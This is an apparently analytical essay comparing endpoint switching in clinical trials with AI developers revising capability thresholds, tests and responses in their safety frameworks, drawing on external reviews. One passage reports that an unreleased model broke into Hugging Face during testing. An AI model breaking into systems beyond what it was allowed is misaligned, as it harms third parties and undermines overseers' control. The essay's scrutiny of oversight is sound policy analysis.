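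A safeguard may also become pointless if equally capable models without it are freely available, or if defenders have fixed the weaknesses an attacker would use. Developers will be tempted to claim this too early, so someone outside the company should check the claim. An outsider should also see every confirmatory test the developer runs. Otherwise a company could repeat a test until the model failed and report only that result.

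The deadline has to be much shorter than in medicine. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so the test was ready this soon only because AISI had started before OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra. The FDA can require a trial to be under way before it approves a drug, which suggests a similar rule for AI. Developers and governments could prepare the harder test while models are still failing the easier one. When the provisional safeguard begins, they could set a deadline for the harder test's result.

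If a developer misses that date, any restriction it has placed on the model can continue. If it released the model because of new safeguards, it should tighten access until the results arrive. OpenAI can already publish such results in the dated list of changes it keeps for Astra's system card, the document describing its safety tests. It used the list in September to correct health results that a setup error had distorted (OpenAI, 2026).

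### Who gains from delay

Suppose a drug with accelerated approval earns its maker $400 million a year, and there is a 50% chance that the confirmatory trial will fail and end sales. Each year of delay is then worth an average of $200 million to the company. A successful trial might raise sales a little, but the company already has most of the market, so it has a financial incentive to delay the trial.

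A developer with a restricted AI model is in nearly the opposite position. If the restrictions cost it $400 million a year and a thorough test has a 50% chance of clearing the model, each year of delay costs it an average of $200 million. It should want the test soon, though it will also want the model to fail, since failing would clear it. If the chance of clearing the model is only 5%, the expected gain from testing a year sooner drops to $20 million, and the company may prefer to spend its staff's time on the next model.

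A developer also has an incentive to leave the question open if "cannot rule out" brings milder restrictions than "reached". OpenAI largely avoided this problem with Astra by tightening security before it had an answer. It then had less to lose by confirming that the threshold was reached than if the serious restrictions had begun only on 1 September.

Once the model is on sale, the incentives look much more like those in medicine.

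| Provisional decision | Bad news that confirmation might bring | Who benefits from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a drug based on a surrogate | The drug doesn't help patients | The drug company |
| Restrict an AI model that may be dangerous | The restrictions were unnecessary | The developer's competitors |
| Release a dangerous model with new safeguards | The safeguards don't work | The developer |

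OpenAI had already accepted that Astra was dangerous enough to restrict, and AISI has now tested whether it was. OpenAI has much more to lose from a test of whether the safeguards work, so an outside deadline would help most there. Medicare's treatment of aducanumab suggests one way to enforce such a deadline. A government or large company buying access to a model could make part of its payment depend on the results of an independent test of the safeguards, so the developer would lose money by delaying it.

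## Endpoint switching in clinical trials

A deadline for confirming a result does little good if the company can change what counts as confirmation. The FDA has sometimes openly allowed this by accepting a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Researchers can also switch endpoints without telling anyone, changing which outcome counts or how they measure it once they know the results or could guess them.

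Suppose researchers plan to judge an antidepressant by patients' average score on a depression scale after eight weeks, and the drug makes no difference to that score. They could drop the outcome from their article, present a secondary outcome such as better sleep as the main one, or add an outcome they had never planned to study, such as days missed from school. They could also keep the scale but use it differently, by comparing scores at six weeks, picking out a single question, or counting the patients whose scores fall below a chosen cut-off. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* discusses a related practice, in which researchers keep the outcome but change the analysis, for example by excluding patients who did not follow the treatment plan.

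### How extra outcomes create false successes

Suppose a drug does nothing, and each outcome in its trial has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, or about 40%

A reader who sees only the successful outcome will assume that the risk of a false positive was 5%. Most trials use a two-sided test, in which half of that 5% consists of results that make the drug look harmful, so the chance of a false success on a single outcome is 2.5%. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is about 22% (1 − 0.975^10), or about nine times as high.

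Outcomes in a real trial usually overlap, since a patient who sleeps better will often be in a better mood, and this overlap lowers the chance. But researchers can also choose among several time points and cut-offs for each outcome, so ten is a modest number. Switching can also exaggerate a real benefit, because the outcome that looks best is often the one most inflated by chance.

Researchers can test ten outcomes fairly if they require stronger evidence for each. With a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5%. Readers can't make that correction themselves unless they know how many outcomes the researchers tested.

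### Study 329

In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. They concluded that the drug was safe and effective for adolescents with depression. The manufacturer, now part of GSK, had funded the trial. The researchers assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo.

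The protocol, the plan written before the trial, named two primary outcomes. Both used the Hamilton scale, on which higher scores mean worse depression. One was the average change in score, and the other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score halved or fell to 8 or less. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the company's data as the protocol had specified. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a gap of 1.6 points. The trial's planners had been looking for a gap of 4. About 67% of patients responded on paroxetine and 55% on placebo. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference on any planned secondary outcome.

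The 2001 article reported four significant benefits, but on outcomes that were not in the protocol. These were the share of patients whose Hamilton score fell to 8 or less, the share whom doctors rated as much improved, and a single question about mood from each of two scales. All four closely resembled planned outcomes. The first, for example, kept the planned cut-off of 8 but dropped the rule about halving the score.

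The company had many results to choose from. Its internal report compared each of the two drugs with placebo on 28 measures, using two ways of handling patients who dropped out, which makes 112 comparisons. If neither drug had any effect, about five or six would have been statistically significant by chance.

According to that report, the four outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan but never received it. The company had formally amended the protocol to make other changes, such as reducing the number of patients, but not to add these outcomes.

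Two of the reanalysts had provided expert help in lawsuits over paroxetine. That matters little for the findings on effectiveness, because their figures for the planned outcomes matched those in the company's own report. Counting harms took more judgment. The 2001 article included five patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, mostly under the label "emotional lability", and one on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 on paroxetine and two on placebo, partly because they included the period when patients were coming off the drugs. The protocol had not specified how to classify side effects, so using a label that hid the problem did not violate it.

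GSK has said that the article reflected the investigators' honestly held views. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to have the article retracted. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the journal was still reviewing the article.

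### How often researchers switch outcomes

Measuring how common endpoint switching is requires comparing trial protocols with the published articles, but for a long time most protocols were private. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) obtained protocols from two Danish ethics committees and compared those of 102 trials approved in 1994 and 1995 with the articles that followed.

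In 82 of these trials, the researchers named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, and 51 of the 82 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. In 26 trials the researchers demoted a planned primary outcome, and in 20 they left one out. In 12 they promoted a lesser outcome to primary, and in 11 they introduced a primary outcome that the protocol never mentioned. Some trials had more than one of these changes. None of the articles disclosed them.

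The discrepancies favoured statistically significant outcomes in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest. These figures therefore don't show that researchers were mainly seeking favourable results. Some of the protocols were also poorly written, so carelessness was probably part of the problem.

The full set of 3,736 outcomes provides better evidence of bias. Among measures of a treatment's benefits, the odds that researchers reported an outcome in full were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant. The odds would differ by that much if, for example, researchers fully reported 71% of significant results and 50% of the others.

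Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, and in all 42 cases the documents showed otherwise. Some of those who later gave reasons for omitting measures of benefit said the result had not been significant.

The Danish figure may be higher than average. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 27 similar comparisons, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

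### Registration and the fall in positive heart trials

Chan and colleagues recommended that researchers register trials and publish their protocols before the trials end. A 1997 US law had already led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers enter their planned outcomes. The site keeps dated versions of each entry, so anyone can see what changed and when. Leading journals later refused to publish trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients.

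In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), the health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the agency that funded CAST. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

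Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the later trials' success rate might have been close to that of the earlier trials.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration caused the fall. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin note that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add much. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running its trials. 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so many of their researchers must have registered them partway through, perhaps without changing any plans.

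Easier outcomes in the earlier trials could explain some of the fall, but not most of it. The primary outcome was something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, compared with four of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted events such as heart attacks and deaths, the share finding a benefit still dropped from seven of 14 to one of 21.

Some of the earlier successes were also real. Beta-blockers after a heart attack and blood-pressure treatment for older people both did well in these trials, and doctors still use them. Perhaps researchers had already found many of the most effective treatments by 2000. A more direct test for endpoint switching would be to compare the earlier trials' protocols with their published articles, as Chan and colleagues did for a set of Danish trials.

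### The dispute over COMPare

Registration makes switching visible only to someone who compares a trial's published outcomes with its planned ones. In late 2015, Goldacre and colleagues did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They took the planned outcomes from the original protocol or, if they couldn't find one, from the registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

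Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journal that had published each one. The published articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes not identified as new, an average of more than five per trial.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
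| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. Several editors objected to the project itself. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that the discrepancies in their articles didn't change the conclusions. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited a lack of space, and the latter added that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol.

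Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge whether a discrepancy made an article misleading, so their figure of 58 trials is not a count of wrong conclusions. The most serious kind of switching was rare in some journals. Articles in the *New England Journal* correctly reported 27 of 28 planned primary outcomes.

But the other replies are weak. Lack of space doesn't explain why a journal would leave out planned outcomes if it prints five unplanned ones. Few doctors could spare the time to check trials themselves, since each one took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours. And the guidelines let researchers replace a poor outcome as long as they disclose the change, which might take a sentence. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and said so in the article.

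The editors also had reason to complain about registries. For one trial, two registries and a protocol from the same period listed three different sets of outcomes. Researchers in that position could report whichever set looked best and truthfully say they had planned it, so a public record prevents switching only if one version is definitive.

### A change made for a good reason

Researchers sometimes have to change the outcome a trial measures because they learn something new. ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, began in February 2020, when doctors knew little about how long Covid-19 lasted. Its original primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, on a scale that eventually had eight categories, from fully active at home to dead.

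Reports from outside the trial then suggested that the illness often lasted longer than expected, according to *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*. If remdesivir shortened a typical hospital stay from 25 days to 20, most patients in both groups would still be in hospital on day 15, and a comparison on that day could miss a valuable benefit. Measuring the time to recovery over four weeks would be more likely to detect it.

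The trial's statisticians proposed that change on 22 March, when 72 patients had enrolled. They did not know who was taking remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. The researchers put the change into the protocol on 2 April. An independent board shared its first analysis of the results on 27 April, according to NIH's *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery*.

Wiki Journal Club's *ACTT 1* notes that the researchers kept the original measure as a key secondary outcome. In the final results, patients recovered in a median of 10 days on remdesivir and 15 on placebo. *Remdesivir in COVID-19* reports that patients on remdesivir also had 1.5 times the placebo group's odds of a better condition on the original scale. The drug would have looked effective on either measure, so its success didn't depend on the switch.

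Some European sites in ACTT-1 couldn't get a matching placebo and used salt water in an opaque bag instead. First10EM, a medical blog, notes that staff might have been able to tell the difference, which could have influenced how they treated and assessed patients. This problem gives little reason to doubt the change of outcome, though, because the statisticians who proposed the change had no data when they did so.

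### Five questions about any change

ACTT-1 and Study 329 both reported outcomes that were not in their original plans. Five questions help explain why the change in ACTT-1 is much easier to trust than the one in Study 329.

| Question | ACTT-1 | Study 329 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the people making the change know the results? | No | Disputed, and the company has not produced the plan it cited |
| Which way does the change cut? | It made a real benefit easier to detect | It turned a failed trial into an apparent success |
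| Is the reason independent of the results? | Yes, it came from outside data on the illness | The reanalysts found no documented scientific reason |
| Do the researchers still report the old outcome? | Yes, as a key secondary outcome | Partly, but they based their conclusion on the new ones |
| Who approved it? | Statisticians without access to the results proposed it, and the team amended the protocol | The company filed no amendment for these outcomes |

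Researchers can sometimes estimate a drug's effect before they learn which patients took it. Suppose half the patients in a trial take a placebo, and researchers expect 50% of that group to recover. If they learn that 65% of all patients recovered, they can infer that the recovery rate on the drug was probably about 80%. Researchers who change a trial's endpoint should therefore disclose any combined figures they had seen before the change, as well as when they learned who was taking the drug.

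A change of endpoint deserves more suspicion when it helps the people making it. In a drug trial, such a change usually makes success easier to show, while in a test of dangerous AI capabilities it makes a safety response less likely. But helping them isn't enough to show that a change was improper, since the change in ACTT-1 also improved the drug's chances.

One way to judge the reason for a switch is to ask whether the researchers would have made the same change if their results had gone the other way. Chan and colleagues accept that a team may drop an outcome if it becomes impossible to measure or new evidence shows it is unreliable. For example, when Pfizer stopped the torcetrapib trial in December 2006, a team using HDL cholesterol as its main outcome would have had good reason to reconsider, based on data from outside its own trial.

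Reporting the old outcome takes little effort and lets readers see whether the change mattered. If the old and new outcomes agree, as they did in ACTT-1, the other questions matter less, but if they disagree, readers need to know why the researchers prefer the new one.

The person who approves a change of endpoint should not know the trial's results or gain from them. Approval from an ethics committee or a regulator is useful, but it can't make up for researchers choosing the new endpoint after seeing the data. They may still have a good reason to switch, such as discovering that a laboratory had been using faulty equipment. They should then report the results for both endpoints and treat the new result as provisional until another trial, with that endpoint named in advance, produces the same result.

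## Changes to AI thresholds as models approached them

Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their safety frameworks while one of their models was close to a capability threshold. There were good reasons for some of the revisions. But a safety framework has more parts that can be changed than a clinical trial does, and a company can avoid a safety response by changing any one of them.

### Test, threshold and response

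Suppose a developer promises to stop training once a model can do a junior engineer's job, and plans to judge this by whether the model completes 80% of a set of engineering tasks. The next model completes 85%, but the developer could still continue training by changing one of three things. It might decide the tasks were too easy and ask its engineers for their opinion instead, which changes the test. It might decide that only a model as good as a senior engineer is dangerous, which changes the threshold. Or it might accept that the model has reached the threshold but publish a report instead of stopping, which changes the response.

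A good argument for one of these changes may not support another. If models have saturated a test, the developer needs a harder test, but saturation is no reason to raise the threshold. The developer may need a different response if pausing would achieve nothing because competitors would continue, but that doesn't make the model any less capable.

| Date | Company | Part changed | Before | After |
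|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Response | Security against theft by employees | An exception for some employees with access to the model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Test | Mostly automated tasks | Mostly a staff survey |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold | AI fully automates an entry-level researcher's work | AI fits two years of progress into one |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Response | A pause if safeguards are inadequate | Risk Reports and non-binding goals |
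| By July 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Double the fastest earlier pace, observed or expected |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold | Broader wording on novel biological weapons | AI substitutes for scarce human experts |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Whole framework | Text mostly from 2023 | A rewrite |

### The survey of 16 staff

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could do everything an entry-level researcher at the company does when working remotely. If a model reached it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to check for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

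The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic individually contacted the five who answered differently and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Its Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

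Anthropic disclosed the five original answers and the follow-ups in the model's system card. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that one of the five people did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and that one had not answered directly. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

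Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 10 of 16 people think a model is below a threshold and the other 6 think it has reached it, but two people in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still 10 to 6. If the company then checks only the six worrying answers, it corrects two of them and the count becomes 12 to 4. The two mistaken reassuring answers remain uncorrected. METR considered this a minor issue in Anthropic's case. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but found nothing in them to suggest that the company had put strong pressure on anyone.

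METR was more concerned about the answer options. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher would have had to choose "unlikely". If all 16 had thought so, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, although a 40% chance is far too high to rule that out. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

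The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey opened with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level out or in. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also doubted that staff could judge the question accurately. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Staff who had barely used Opus 4.6 would have found it even harder to guess what the model could do with better tools.

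METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it was automating an important field of research. Anthropic also gave METR private evidence supporting the conclusion, including examples of the model's mistakes. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the model, although the survey was not good evidence for its conclusion.

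### A new threshold in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. The previous version had two thresholds for automated AI research, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. According to GovAI, version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold for a model that could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had already used this as its working definition of the higher threshold, so the change in effect removed the lower one.

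There is a good argument that the old wording was poor. METR pointed out in its review of the February report that if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people chose only the direction of the research, progress could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing any researcher. A threshold based on the pace of progress would cover that case and is closer to what people are worried about.

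However, this argument supports adding the new threshold, not removing the old one. A company could check whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher before using the model widely. A doubling in the pace of progress may become visible only after AI has been doing much of the research for months. The new threshold measures something closer to the danger but is likely to give a later warning.

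The change does poorly on the first of the five questions about endpoint switching, which is whether the people making the change knew the results. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold, and it already had the survey answers. The change also made a safety response less likely in the short term, since a model could now replace an entry-level researcher without crossing any threshold.

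Anthropic does better on the other questions. The old wording was weak regardless of how Opus 4.6 performed. Anthropic's reporting was also much more open than Study 329's. The company announced the change and still assessed Opus 4.6 against full automation in its February report, so readers could see the result under the old standard.

The approval process is harder to judge. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust can ask hard questions, but unlike the statisticians in the remdesivir trial, nobody in this process is kept unaware of the test results.

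### The dropped pause commitment

Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on this version, called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in it.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company may do little good. If its competitors carried on, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

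The old commitment was never as firm as many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

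In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "ambitious but achievable" rather than as hard commitments. It promises to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals when a model reaches the threshold for automated research. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, but it no longer promises that security unconditionally. It kept its protections against chemical and biological misuse, and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

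GovAI describes the main objections to the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced intense public criticism, and perhaps government action, if it had released a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would have shown convincingly that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. It will not have the same effect if the company reports that the risk is unacceptable and then explains why it is going ahead. Other developers, many of whom copied Anthropic's first policy, may treat the change as permission to weaken their own.

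GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Keeping the promise and relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a different perverse incentive, to argue that its model added little to the existing danger. But the reviewers noted that the new system relies largely on Anthropic setting its own goals and judging its own progress. They argued that if unequal rules are the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that applies to everyone.

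Anthropic's argument about competitors doesn't depend on any test result, which counts in its favour. But competition was already fierce when Anthropic first made the promise in 2023, so that alone doesn't explain the timing. It had become much clearer how hard the promise would be to keep. In his post, Karnofsky emphasises how much work even the existing level of security had taken, and says that the highest level isn't currently possible.

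### A speed-up of almost two

By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the threshold for automated research again. Meeting it now requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace anyone sustained before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

This revision could delay a warning or bring it forward. Suppose a measure of AI ability rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, but by 15 points a year during its fastest sustained stretch. Doubling the average would take 20 points a year, while doubling the fastest pace would take 30. A company progressing at 25 points a year would have met the first standard but not the second. But the new wording explicitly counts progress that the company expects, so the warning could come earlier.

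Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models did not meet the threshold. According to a news report on the investment site Webull, the company also said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

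Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

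The 1.97 figure comes from a single indicator, so it isn't METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. It is also much more precise than the evidence supports, so it can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. In a later analysis that included models up to October, METR used a combined index of benchmarks to estimate the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

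With errors that large, Anthropic could not rule out in August that its models had reached the threshold. It came close to saying so privately, but told the public that the models were below it. Its best estimate was below two, and it did tell the public that its confidence had fallen. But someone who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

The wording about expected progress makes the August verdict harder to defend. A company that thinks its research is already moving almost twice as fast, and whose models keep improving, should probably expect to reach a twofold speedup unless it has reason to think progress will level off. This also depends on how far ahead the company has to look.

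### What METR found in November

On 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic's low-risk July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. It drew on a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let it interview staff. METR did not get to try the unreleased models itself.

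Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it was as little as 1.3 times or as much as three times as fast. Their subjective estimate was that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the increase.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still have explained the recent gains as a single jump. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in pace look more likely.

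METR also saw informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. A researcher may write code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day and still have to wait a week for the training run. The polls support METR's earlier doubts about using staff surveys to measure the pace of AI research, though this time the answers made AI look more powerful, not less.

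Readers can't check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. That is a real drawback, but Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a list of the methods that doubled its pace could help other companies do the same.

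In early November, Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, argued that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

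If Anthropic is right about that, its models may not have doubled the pace of progress by July, and the August estimate could have been correct. If Cotra is right, the company was late. The disagreement hardly changes what Anthropic has to do next, because observed and expected progress both count.

### Security, biology and OpenAI's rewrite

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The company no longer had to guard against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic presented this as a minor change. People who work with the weights are especially hard to stop, and it is reasonable to deal with outside criminals first.

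Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew whether the exception covered a handful of engineers or a large share of the staff. He also argued that a company shouldn't lower its requirements at the last minute in order to meet them. The timing is the main reason for suspicion. When Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in May, it must have known how close its security came to the old one. Any good reason for the exception would also have applied a year earlier.

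The change to the threshold for novel biological weapons is harder to assess. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as one of two thresholds the company had updated since its previous report. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new wording considers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts. Testers can compare a model with experts more easily than they can measure "help" in general. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. For example, a model might greatly speed up a team that already has experts without replacing any of them.

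The narrower wording can only make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic could have answered most of Mowshowitz's objection by keeping the broader definition and using the new one as its first test. Anthropic also removed all mention of radiological and nuclear risks and cyber operations in Version 3.0, without giving a reason. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have decided these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but without an explanation, nobody can judge whether the reason was independent of the test results.

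OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework while it was assessing Astra. On 18 August 2026, it said that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the models it was building. Constantin reports that OpenAI made the decision because it had found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber ability, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. A framework focused on releases could easily miss the danger shown by the break-in, since the model caused harm before any customer had used it.

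A company that rewrites its rules while a model is at the threshold might write rules that the model can satisfy. OpenAI's actions over the following weeks were fairly reassuring. It made its new monitoring compulsory for the reinforcement learning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which tightened the response immediately. It also rated Astra Critical two weeks later, without waiting for a new definition. OpenAI knew the results when it began the rewrite, but it did not use the rewrite to avoid acting on them. Whether the new framework is stricter overall will depend on its wording.

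### Do costly triggers discourage honesty?

Anthropic's argument about perverse incentives could apply to any of these cases. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold is very burdensome, the people who decide will look harder for reasons not to declare it. They can do this without lying, by asking for one more test or following up only the worrying answers to a survey.

A weaker response may prevent more harm than a stronger one if companies are more willing to trigger it. Suppose a pause would prevent 80% of the expected harm from a dangerous model, but a company that has to pause will declare the threshold reached only 20% of the time when it should. Committing to a pause then prevents 16% of the harm (0.2 × 80%). A milder response that would prevent only 30% of the harm, but that the company triggers 90% of the time when it should, prevents 27%. The pause is better only if the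 company would trigger it at least 34% of the time when it should.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Events in 2026 partly fit Anthropic's argument. Nine months after making the response to its automated research threshold much milder, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It might have been slower to declare this if doing so had required a pause.

But companies have also declared that models reached thresholds when the required response was demanding. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 on an unclear result, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical after slowing its own research. Both companies had the necessary safeguards ready or nearly ready, so neither faced a long pause. Perhaps companies are honest about thresholds when the response is manageable. If so, the incentive problem is worst for the most dangerous models.

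If the people who stand to lose from a pause shouldn't be trusted to declare one necessary, another solution is to have someone else declare it and keep the response as strong as before. Anthropic has said that broader outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to carry it out. METR's November review weakens that claim, although METR depended on Anthropic for access and could not publish most of its best evidence.

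### Honouring a threshold that seems wrong

Mowshowitz thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe that crossing it "should not count". An if-then commitment is meant to settle the response before anyone has a model to release. Once a developer has one, people in a hurry will find reasons why this crossing is harmless, and some will sound good. If a company never accepts a setback to honour a threshold it now considers foolish, outsiders have little reason to believe it would accept one for a threshold it still considers sensible.

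He thinks companies should sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because a company that could never loosen a rule would be afraid to adopt a strict one. But he wants the bar for loosening to be much higher than it is now, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold.

Mowshowitz also doubts that developers will follow this advice. He expects them to change or ignore a threshold if the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release. That gives some support to using judgment instead of fixed rules, but the argument depends on the companies continuing to judge well as the stakes rise, and outsiders can't tell in advance whether they will.

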